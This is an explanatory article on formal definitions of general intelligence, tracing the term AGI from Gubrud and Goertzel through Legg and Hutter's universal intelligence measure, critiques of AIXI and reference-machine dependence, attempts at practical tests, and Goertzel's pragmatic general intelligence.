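# Formal definitions of general intelligence and the dispute over what counts as AGI

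## Where the term AGI came from and what the first definitions disagreed about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can solve many kinds of problems, including kinds that nobody built it to solve. People who use the term agree on little beyond that. Its opposite is narrow AI, which does one task or family of tasks and cannot apply its skill to others. The standard example is a chess program, which may beat every human but cannot plan a train journey.

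In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), George Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is by comparing a pocket calculator with the first large language models. The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but extremely narrow. The language models, programs that learned to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task a user typed. Musser adds that AGI arrived several years ago by some of the older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

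### Agents, environments, policies and rewards

Most attempts to define general intelligence formally use the same few terms. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it interacts with, which the formulas model as a rule, μ, that turns past actions into new observations and rewards. A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is meeting its current goal. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. None of these terms implies a mind, and even a thermostat counts as an agent.

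Suppose a commuter has to be at work by nine. Each morning the commuter looks at the sky (an observation) and takes the bicycle or the bus (an action). The streets, the weather and the bus company make up the environment. Arriving on time earns a reward of 1, and arriving late earns 0. "Bicycle when dry, bus when wet" is a policy. The bicycle is on time on 95% of dry days, and the bus is on time on 80% of dry days and 60% of wet ones. In a five-day week with one wet day, this policy earns an expected 4 × 0.95 + 0.60 = 4.4 points, while the policy "always take the bus" earns 4 × 0.80 + 0.60 = 3.8.

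If the commuter moves to a hilly city where buses have their own lane, the bicycle is on time on only half of dry days and the bus on 99% of all days. "Bicycle when dry, bus when wet" drops to 4 × 0.50 + 0.99 = 2.99 points, and "always the bus" rises to 4.95. The ranking has reversed because a score depends on both the policy and the environment.

But a policy can also use everything the agent has seen so far. A commuter who tries each for a few weeks, counts the late days, and keeps the better one will usually do well in both cities without being told which city it is. This is close to what researchers mean by generality. The hard part is deciding how many cities to include in the score, how much each should count, and whether it matters how long the commuter takes to decide.

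### A title for a book

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He worried that self-replicating factories, or a military industry fully automated by AI, would make any confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can stand in for people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". These systems need not copy the brain or be conscious.

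Gubrud was concerned with machines replacing people. People get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, and this had always limited how fast states could arm. A machine that can run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle removes that limit. A definition based on the jobs a machine can take over was enough for this argument, and he wrote only a few lines on it.

The term spread from a different source. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI". According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's term "strong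 AI" implied that existing programs were "weak", which seemed needlessly dismissive of programs like the chess player Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Someone told Goertzel about Gubrud's paper a few years later.

Goertzel has never strongly defended the term AGI. In his view, "artificial" suggests a tool, no real system will ever be totally general, and nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means outside highly abstract mathematics. In its favor, the name had a link to the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, and contained the letters "AI".

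The book *Artificial General Intelligence* is dated 2007, though Goertzel remembers the year as 2005. Its preface, by Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), opens with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's complaint that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Many of the contributors shared this complaint. Pei Wang writes in his online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, updated in 2026), that many AGI researchers see AGI as the original AI, with "general" added to distinguish it from the specialised work that had come to be called AI.

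Goertzel and Pennachin define AGI, "loosely speaking", as a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control. Such a system can also solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was created. The requirement that it learn to solve new problems has lasted best, but self-understanding appears in none of the more careful definitions that the editors go on to discuss.

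They also explain why they did not use "human-level intelligence", a phrase that several workshops were using at the time. The systems in the book do not necessarily imitate the brain. People are also very good at some tasks and very bad at others, so it is hard to define "the human level" for a machine built very differently. The book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives examples. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. People would also fail a reversed imitation game in which they had to pass for a pocket calculator.

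The objection is a good one, but it is hard to define "general" without referring to humans, the one example everybody knows, and the editors did not quite manage it. The first item in the same chapter's list of what an AGI should be able to do is solving problems without restriction to a domain "in the same sense that a human can". The editors admit that the list may be too anthropomorphic.

### Three definitions and one awkward machine

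The opening chapter discusses three definitions that later work kept returning to. Goertzel's own, the shortest, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. It descends from a line about behaving appropriately under unpredictable conditions, in a 1970s book on robots by Nels Winkless and Iben Browning. That line explains why a chess program seems unintelligent, since a chessboard is very predictable. But predictability depends on the observer, and Pennachin and Goertzel concede that a creature able to live in ten dimensions might find our world as predictable as we find chess. Complexity also depends on the observer, so they call their definition subjective.

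Marcus Hutter's definition, from a later chapter of the book, uses mathematics to remove the subjectivity. Roughly, it ranks agents by their expected reward across all environments that a computer program could generate, giving simpler environments more weight. Pennachin and Goertzel thought their phrase might prove equivalent to Hutter's formula, given suitable definitions of "achieve", "complex" and "goals".

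Pei Wang, who also has a chapter in the book, defines intelligence as a kind of adaptation in which a system learns from experience and adjusts to its surroundings despite having "insufficient knowledge and resources" for its tasks. The system must work with finite computing power and within time limits, with no restriction on what may come up.

These sound like three descriptions of one thing, and Legg and Hutter (2007) found similar overlap across the wider literature. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, they gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and argued that many mean the same thing in different words. Three features recurred: an agent interacting with an environment, success at some goal, and the ability to adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition, that intelligence "measures an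 agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

The definition that Legg and Hutter distilled does not mention any limit on the agent's means, although four of the eighteen definitions they list from AI researchers do. Wang's is one of the four. Kurzweil wrote of using limited resources, including time. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote of "some limits of speed and complexity", and David Poole and colleagues wrote of finite computation.

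The first definitions disagreed about whether AIXI is intelligent. AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, which uses unlimited computing power to choose the best action in light of every computable environment it might be in, so nobody could build it. Pennachin and Goertzel say that AIXI and its time-limited variant are the most intelligent programs in the book if intelligence is judged by complex goals in complex environments. AIXI also ranks highest under Hutter's definition, by construction. On Pennachin and Goertzel's reading of Wang's definition, however, AIXI is not intelligent at all, because it only emulates intelligence by a wasteful search through programs.

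Pennachin and Goertzel find it unintuitive to call AIXI unintelligent, because it can solve any problem at least as well as any finite system can. Wang's chapter contains an answer to this objection, though he does not direct it at AIXI. For Wang, an unintelligent system can still be capable. A reliable, mindless machine is better for adding two numbers than an intelligent, fallible one. More generally, a system with enough knowledge and resources to solve a problem is usually the better choice because it guarantees the answer. A system needs intelligence when no such guarantee is available, so a machine that never runs short of computing power has much less need for it.

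Two imaginary commuters illustrate how Goertzel and Hutter's use of the word "intelligence" differs from Wang's. The first can think forever without being late, and considers every possible city that fits the evidence so far. The second has two minutes, remembers that the bus was late on Tuesday, and takes the bicycle. The first will arrive on time at least as often. For Goertzel and Hutter, that settles which commuter is more intelligent. For Wang, the first commuter has merely escaped the difficulty of deciding in limited time. No experiment could resolve this disagreement, because both sides agree about everything the two commuters will do.

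Even on Wang's terms, calling AIXI "not intelligent at all" may be too strong. AIXI has unlimited resources, but it starts out ignorant of its environment and has to learn. In his chapter, Wang describes reasoning systems that face scarcity in some respects but not others as intelligent "in certain aspects". AIXI is not the kind of reasoning system he was assessing, but it seems fairer to call it partly intelligent too.

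The disagreement also affects what work remains. Pennachin and Goertzel reason that if intelligence is the maximisation of some function of behaviour, then Hutter has already shown what an intelligent program would do, and creating AGI is a matter of saving time and memory. Wang saw coping with too little time and memory as the whole problem, so for him an ideal agent that ignores both limits barely begins to address it. Pennachin and Goertzel proposed a compromise, a separate term, "efficient intelligence", that takes resources into account. But AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would still count as "intelligent" without qualification, which is what the two sides dispute.

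The word "general" is similarly ambiguous. Wang distinguishes between systems that can solve every problem humans can solve, systems that can solve every computable problem, and systems that can *try* to solve any problem they can represent. AIXI is general in roughly the second sense, and Wang intends the third for NARS, his own reasoning system. Critics sometimes take "general" to mean able to solve all problems without exception, but according to Wang, no AGI researcher has proposed that.

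### What a definition should do

If facts cannot settle which of these definitions to use, the choice requires other standards. Wang borrows his from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar problem when replacing the vague everyday concept of "probability" with an exact one. *Working Definition*, a page from the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, quotes Carnap's four requirements. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, have exact rules of use, be useful for stating general laws or theorems (which Carnap calls "fruitful"), and be as simple as the other three requirements permit.

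In his chapter, Wang applies these criteria to intelligence. To meet the similarity criterion, a definition must count normal human beings as intelligent, and most animals and ordinary computers as much less intelligent or not intelligent at all. To be exact, it must not rely on "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", which are no clearer than "intelligence". To be fruitful, it must make clear what researchers may assume and what they must build.

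None of the three definitions does well on every criterion. Goertzel's is simple and close to ordinary usage, but it is not exact. Hutter's is exact and has led to theorems, but Pennachin and Goertzel judged the work more exciting in theory than in practice, since even the time-limited version of AIXI has to try an enormous number of programs before choosing one. Wang's gives engineers specific problems to prepare for, such as a full memory, a new task that arrives while the system is busy, or new knowledge that contradicts the old. It is further from ordinary usage, since most people would call a machine that outperforms everyone intelligent even if it didn't meet his definition. Carnap did permit "considerable differences" from common use, which partly justifies Wang's departure from it. Wang also reports that critics find his sense of "general" vague, because nobody has fully formalised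 it.

Carnap ranked simplicity below the other three requirements but did not say how to weigh those three against each other, so each author can choose. Wang applied the criteria in 2007 and again in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and preferred his own definition both times. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also starts from Carnap, finds the existing definitions too centred on humans to compare people with machines fairly, and proposes a new one. The criteria are useful for showing what a definition gives up, but they have not settled which definition is best.

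Some of the confusion arises because people use "definition" for three different things. A definition states what intelligence is, a measure assigns an amount of it, and a test is a procedure people can carry out to get evidence of that amount. For a commuter, being punctual *means* arriving by nine, the share of days on time *measures* it, and watching the office door for a fortnight *tests* it. An unrepresentative fortnight could make the test result misleading even if the definition is sound.

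In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring erased the distinction between a definition and a test when he wrote that intelligence is "what is measured by intelligence tests". On that view, no intelligence test could be wrong. Pennachin and Goertzel keep the distinction when they discuss the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. They treat it as a test and not a definition, because they consider passing sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary. Hutter's definition includes a measure, but no one can run an agent through every computable environment, as the measure requires. Wang treats intelligence as a matter of degree but gives no number for it.

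An operational definition ties the term AGI to a test or threshold that a system passes or fails. Public claims about AGI can't be checked without such a definition, but they often lack one. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that neither named a definition, test or threshold, so the society had to check the claim against tests that other researchers had proposed.

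## Universal intelligence: performance averaged over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but this definition provides no way to compare two agents. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turn it into a formula that gives every possible agent a single number. The formula requires choosing how to score an agent in one environment, which environments to include, and how much weight to give each, and the choice of weights has caused most of the problems.

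### Building the measure

In Legg and Hutter's model, the agent and its environment take turns forever. Their example is a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess "one". With biased coins, another guess may do better, and a player who keeps count will learn this from the results. Legg and Hutter rely on rewards because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog or a simple program, but both can learn which actions earn rewards.

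The value V of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. If one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn, the first leads by about 90 points to 36 after 100 turns, but the second leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate makes the agent ignore rewards beyond some horizon. How long the horizon needs to be depends on the environment, since looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

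Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time, and V always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose arriving on time earns the commuter 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. Always taking a bus that is on time on 80% of days then has a value of 0.8.

The measure covers every environment of this kind that a computer program can simulate. These include random environments, because a short program can compute the odds of a coin toss even though no program can predict the outcome. A wider class would include environments with no finite description, in which nobody could test an agent.

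Since there are infinitely many computable environments, they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests depend on the same rule. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5.

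Kolmogorov complexity, K, makes "simple" exact. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. An environment μ has the weight 2^−K(μ), so each extra bit of program halves the weight, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Universal intelligence, Υ(π), is the weighted sum of an agent's values over all environments μ:

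Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

If only three environments existed, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist with values of 0, 0 and 1 would score 1/32, or about 0.03. A mediocre all-rounder with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 would score 0.15 + 0.0625 + 0.003, or about 0.22, which is about seven times as much.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not on how hard it is to do well there. For example, a complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

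### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter try the formula on a series of agents to see whether it ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, though above zero, since some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is high, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the other environments.

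A very simple learner does better than both. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation, picks the best action 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. This is enough to exploit simple regularities in a great many environments. It fails in an environment that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, because the table doesn't record the previous action. The best policy there is to alternate "up" and "down", which a version that remembers the last two turns learns to do.

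Even the version with the longer memory tries to maximize only its next reward. Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show where this fails. Resting at the bottom on turn k earns 2^−(k+4). Climbing earns nothing, but the agent slides down on the following turn, and sliding on turn k earns 2^−k. If the agent's first move is turn 1, resting forever earns 1/32 + 1/64 + …, or 1/16 in total. Climbing at every opportunity earns 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 1/3. An agent that adds up its estimates for the next two rewards will find that climbing earns more.

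Legg and Hutter infer that each of these improvements raises universal intelligence. For memory, the inference is open to doubt, because a bigger table takes longer to fill. The simpler learner may collect more reward in environments where most of it comes early.

AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises expected reward under the same weights that the measure uses. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^−K(μ), and adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis fits what has happened so far. It then works out the expected future reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. But no program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate AIXI's choices or Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They point out that mathematicians define a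 random sequence as one with no regularity, although no finite set of tests could establish that.

Legg and Hutter do not know where people come in this ranking. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning programs.

One early objection was that no agent can be better than another across all problems, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that all methods do equally well on average when every problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems do not apply because their measure weights problems unequally. They are right, but the ranking of agents therefore depends heavily on the weights, which depend on the reference machine.

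### The choice of reference machine

Any universal computer can simulate any other given a translation program, so changing the reference machine changes K by at most the length of the translator. This difference hardly matters for very long strings. But the translator can be long, and a difference of n bits in K becomes a factor of 2^n in the weights.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) gives an extreme case. If someone tosses a coin a million times and records the results, a random program on an ordinary machine has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000 of printing exactly that record. Another machine can be built that prints the record when its program is "0", and that treats any program beginning with "1" as the ordinary machine would treat the remaining digits. This machine is still universal, but a random program on it prints the record more than half the time.

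Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that one can choose any environment and find a reference machine for which that environment alone determines any agent's score to within an arbitrarily small margin. Legg and Hutter had admitted that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

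In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, a damaging critique of Hutter's own theory, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that the choice of universal Turing machine can shift an agent's score across nearly the whole possible range, even for AIXI.

A bad choice of machine does limited harm to a program that only predicts, because the program receives the same data whatever it believes, and a different machine adds only a fixed number of errors. An agent's actions, however, partly determine what it observes. If its prior (the weights it starts with) makes some action look disastrous, the agent never takes that action and never learns that the prior was wrong.

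Leike and Hutter exploit this with what they call a dogmatic prior. They start with any policy that a program can carry out, such as always taking the bus, and construct an environment that behaves exactly like the usual mixture of all computable environments as long as the agent keeps to the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, which they call going to hell. The prior gives this environment about 99% of the weight and divides the remaining 1% among all the computable environments in their usual proportions.

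While the agent takes the bus, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so no experience can shift the 99%. Taking the bicycle has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, even if everything goes perfectly when the threat is empty. An AIXI with this prior will therefore take the bus every day unless its expected reward from doing so falls to about 0.01. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent must predict a sequence of bits and has a dogmatic prior in favour of a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI keeps to that policy, although guessing at random would get half of them right.

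AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum. If a policy does terribly on the ordinary measure, AIXI with a dogmatic prior favouring that policy will imitate it for long enough to score almost as badly.

One can also keep AIXI unchanged and choose the measure's reference machine so that AIXI scores badly. Suppose that AIXI's first action is "left" and that "do nothing" is also available. In one environment, starting with "left" leads to hell, while starting with anything else leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. Rewards are averaged over time, so heaven has a value of 1 and hell a value of 0. If the reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and all the others together 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. An agent that never does anything scores at least 0.999 × 1 = 0.999, which is within 0.001 of the maximum because no score can exceed 1. Leike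 and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to prove more generally that, for any computable policy, some reference machine puts that policy's score as close to the maximum as one likes.

AIXI acts reasonably in this example, since it cannot determine in advance what "left" will lead to. An AIXI that used the rigged machine's weights would avoid "left" and get the top score. Hibbard likewise notes that AIXI is the most intelligent agent if the measure and AIXI use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

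Pareto optimality is a standard that doesn't require weighting the environments. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal machine is used to define it, which once seemed a point in its favour. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes the policy's choice where the two first differ, and 0 forever if it makes the rival's.

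### Whether some machines are more natural than others

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs "should be considered unnatural", but it is hard to say what makes them unnatural without relying on taste. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the machine itself, and Hibbard mentions picking the machine with the fewest internal states. Such a rule would exclude many contrived machines, but counting states needs its own justification.

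Another idea is to require short translators in both directions between the candidate and a trusted machine. This excludes Müller's rigged machine, because an ordinary machine needs the million coin tosses to imitate it. It works less well against a dogmatic prior. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, a machine with a dogmatic prior can imitate the ordinary machine with about 10 extra bits when the margin is 0.001. The other direction takes as many bits as a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and the margin, plus a constant, and the policy "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. The rule also presupposes a trusted machine, and finding one was the original problem.

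Müller tried to measure how natural a universal machine is without presupposing anything. His rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single extra bit, whereas the ordinary one needs a million bits to imitate the rigged one. He therefore considered a random walk among all universal machines, in which each machine is fed random bits and the walk moves, with each bit, to whichever machine is now being imitated. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, that share could measure how natural the machine is. Contrived machines would have tiny shares because the walk would hardly ever reach them.

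The walk does not settle, as Müller shows by constructing an endless chain of machines. Each machine imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain, so the walk has a real chance of entering the chain and never leaving. Restricting the walk to a smaller set of machines can make it settle, but someone has to choose the set.

Müller also gives a more general reason for pessimism. Relabelling a machine's outputs by a fixed, computable rule, such as swapping every 0 and 1, produces another machine that is just as natural, because the labels are only a convention. But relabelling can change which outputs have short programs. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this problem. He has proved this only for his own method, though no one has found a way round the problem. The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett has since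 raised a related difficulty about the interpreter that turns a program into behaviour.

Researchers could still agree on one simple machine by convention, as they did on the metre, but this would not restore the objectivity that Legg and Hutter listed among the virtues of their measure. Switching to another machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, whereas the longer of two tables is still longer when measured in feet.

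### Simple environments and free computation

Even with a reasonable machine, the weights heavily favour simple environments. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in the rest almost completely determines its score. A hundred bits is about as much information as a dozen typed characters. An agent could raise its score more by improving slightly at guessing games than by mastering medicine. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because they wanted the measure to reward the use of Occam's razor, but people who call a doctor intelligent probably don't have guessing games in mind. Goertzel's later generalisation replaces these weights with ones that reflect the environments and goals an agent is likely to meet.

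Alexander's own alternative replaces numerical scores with a vote among environments, each of which votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out every reasonable way of combining the votes except making one voter a dictator. With infinitely many, fair rules exist, and Alexander proves some attractive results about them, including that more intelligent members make a more intelligent team. But mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down a specific example of such a rule. Different rules can also rank the same two agents differently, so the comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of voting rule instead of an arbitrary choice of machine.

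Another objection, on which Wang and Hutter disagree, is that the measure ignores how much computation an agent uses, because the environment does not advance until the agent has decided. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out limits on computation. They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable fact about the world, a definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable, it would be odd to deny that a vastly more powerful computer was intelligent. They add that a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They apply the same reasoning to a huge table of precomputed answers, which would be intelligent by their definition if it did well in enough environments.

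The rat example shows that people do not divide intelligence by brain size. It does not show that speed is irrelevant, because people would not be impressed by a rat that took a year to answer each question. The measure rewards learning from few observations, which Legg and Hutter call being "data efficient", but it does not account for how much computation the agent does between observations.

### Attempts at a usable test

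A real test has to replace K with something computable, use a finite number of environments, and stop at some point. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to design one that would work for a person, an ape, a program or an extraterrestrial, at any speed and any level of ability. They call it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate of intelligence, which improves the longer the test runs.

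Many of the computable environments in Legg and Hutter's formula are unsuitable for short tests because they give the same reward whatever the agent does, or respond too late for any examiner to wait. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments that distinguish between agents, respond immediately, and are balanced so that scores from different environments can be combined fairly. They give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. Their test also adapts to the examinee to avoid environments that are far too easy or far too hard. Two of its four versions take the agent's speed into account, which partly answers the objection about computing resources.

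Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, used a simplified version, without the adaptation or the timing. They gave the same test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The test had seven environments, each a network of three to nine cells. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved around the network in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The examinee could see both figures but did not know which was which, and had to work out where to move. The test took 350 moves, or roughly 20 minutes for a person. A random agent would average 0.

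The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex, and this correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for the people (−0.26).

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that their test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university researcher. They had tuned the algorithm's settings on 400 combinations beforehand, and Good and Evil repeated fixed sequences without reacting to anything. A sample of 20 people could also have missed a modest difference. Still, the result fits Legg and Hutter's suspicion that humans might not score very high. The researchers rejected the result because they already believed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. That belief is surely right in the everyday sense of "intelligent", but a test that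 has to agree with it can't be independent evidence for it.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspect that the randomly structured environments in that trial suited algorithms better than people. Their own test stays closer to the original formula. They generate programs at random, one bit at a time, instead of calculating K. Any particular program of n bits has probability 2^−n of being generated, so the sampling itself gives shorter programs more weight. The score, which they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is the agent's average reward over the sampled environments.

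They used BF, a programming language with eight instructions, as the reference machine and added a ninth instruction that produces random symbols. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a turn. One bit in each program determines whether the sign of all its rewards is reversed, so an agent acting at random averages zero.

They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as they expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores all observations. Three increasingly refined versions of Q-learning came next, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, scored highest. In shorter trials every score fell and MC-AIXI lost first place, because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The ranking can therefore depend on the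 length of the trial, which is the weakness in the argument that more memory always means more intelligence.

The sampled programs also bear on Alexander's complaint about simple environments. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with under five were not very interesting. But by 30 symbols, or roughly 100 bits, many environments seemed "quite incomprehensible" to Legg and Veness. So an environment below Alexander's threshold need not be trivial, at least for a human observer.

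Legg and Veness call the measure's dependence on the reference machine perhaps its most worrying potential problem. Their results stayed much the same when they varied the number of symbols, swapped the order of observations and rewards, and raised the computing limit, but these were all small changes to one machine, BF. They took some comfort from BF being the first and only machine they had tried, since this made it less likely that the sensible ranking was a fluke, but they accepted that others would have to repeat the test on different machines.

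## Pragmatic general intelligence: performance on the goals and environments an agent meets

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't account for which environments a machine is likely to meet or how much computing it does in them. Goertzel tried to add both, starting with the amount of computing.

In the 2007 volume, Pennachin and Goertzel define "efficient intelligence" as the ability to achieve intelligence using severely limited resources. They illustrate it with an imaginary computer IQ test, the CIQ. A program that scores 500 on 5,000 machines is more intelligent than one that scores 100 on a single machine, but its efficient intelligence is lower because it earns 0.1 points per machine rather than 100.

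Dividing points by the number of machines makes sense only if 500 points is five times as much as 100, as it is with kilograms. IQ points don't work that way, because psychologists set the average at 100 and count up and down from there. Even if points did work that way, a buyer could not add them up across machines, because five copies of the smaller program might fail on every problem that only the larger one can solve.

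The content of the test matters too. Pennachin and Goertzel think that human intelligence is "not all that general", because so much of it serves situations that people met during their evolution. Someone with poor social sense but strong logic could slowly reason through a difficult social problem that another person would solve at once. A test with no time limit and no social problems would not show this difference.

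### From one formula to three

In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) adapts Legg and Hutter's formula to people and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with specialisation. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013) explain the changes at length in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1*.

Pragmatic general intelligence first replaces Legg and Hutter's weight for each environment μ, 2^−K(μ), with ν(μ), where ν (the Greek letter nu) can be any probability distribution over environments. Using Legg and Hutter's weights for ν recovers their measure. To fit mortality into this scheme, Goertzel and colleagues describe a special action that stands for death. An agent that takes it must repeat it forever and never earns another reward, so an agent that lives for 70 years loses every reward that depends on a longer pattern.

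Goertzel and colleagues next add goals, because they consider it unrealistic for people to receive their rewards from outside, as Legg and Hutter's agents do. Someone who wants true love, world peace and interesting theorems chose those goals personally, and nobody else can tell for certain whether they have been achieved. In the new model, a goal g is a function that maps the history so far to a reward between 0 and 1, and the environment sends the agent a symbol for the current goal. The symbol need not explain the goal, so the agent may have to work out its meaning from other observations, like a new employee told only to keep the customers happy. A second prior, γ (gamma), sets the weight of each goal in a given environment, so that passing an exam has a high weight at a university and almost none on a fishing boat.

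Finally, goals have time-scales. The indicator τ (tau) equals 1 if it makes sense to judge a goal over a given number of steps, and 0 otherwise. One afternoon is long enough to judge how well someone sorts mail, but not how well they manage a pension fund.

V(π, μ, g, T) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, with goal g in force, over the time interval T. Pragmatic general intelligence, Π(π), is the weighted sum of these values over all environments, goals and intervals, where |T| is the length of an interval:

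Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, |T|) × V(π, μ, g, T)

Efficient pragmatic general intelligence also charges for resources. Q is the amount that an agent uses, with time, memory and energy combined into one number, and η(Q) (eta) is the probability that it uses exactly that amount. The sum now runs over Q as well:

Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, |T|) × V(π, μ, g, T) × η(Q) / Q

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) restates these definitions with one misprint. The text introducing the efficient measure uses ν for the prior over goals, but the formula correctly uses γ.

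Neither sum shows whether an agent does fairly well everywhere or superbly in a few places, so Goertzel adds a third measure, intellectual breadth. He defines a context as a combination of an environment, a goal and an interval. For each context, he multiplies the agent's achievement per unit of resources by the context's weight, then divides by the total over all contexts. The results are shares p that add up to 1. Breadth is their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how evenly the shares are spread. It is 0 if one context supplies the whole total, and log₂ n if n contexts supply equal shares. The 2013 version also measures each achievement relative to the best that any agent manages in that context, so agents don't score as narrow just because a task is hard for all of them.

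Goertzel and colleagues can then define narrow AI as an agent with relatively high efficient pragmatic general intelligence but relatively low breadth, given the chosen priors.

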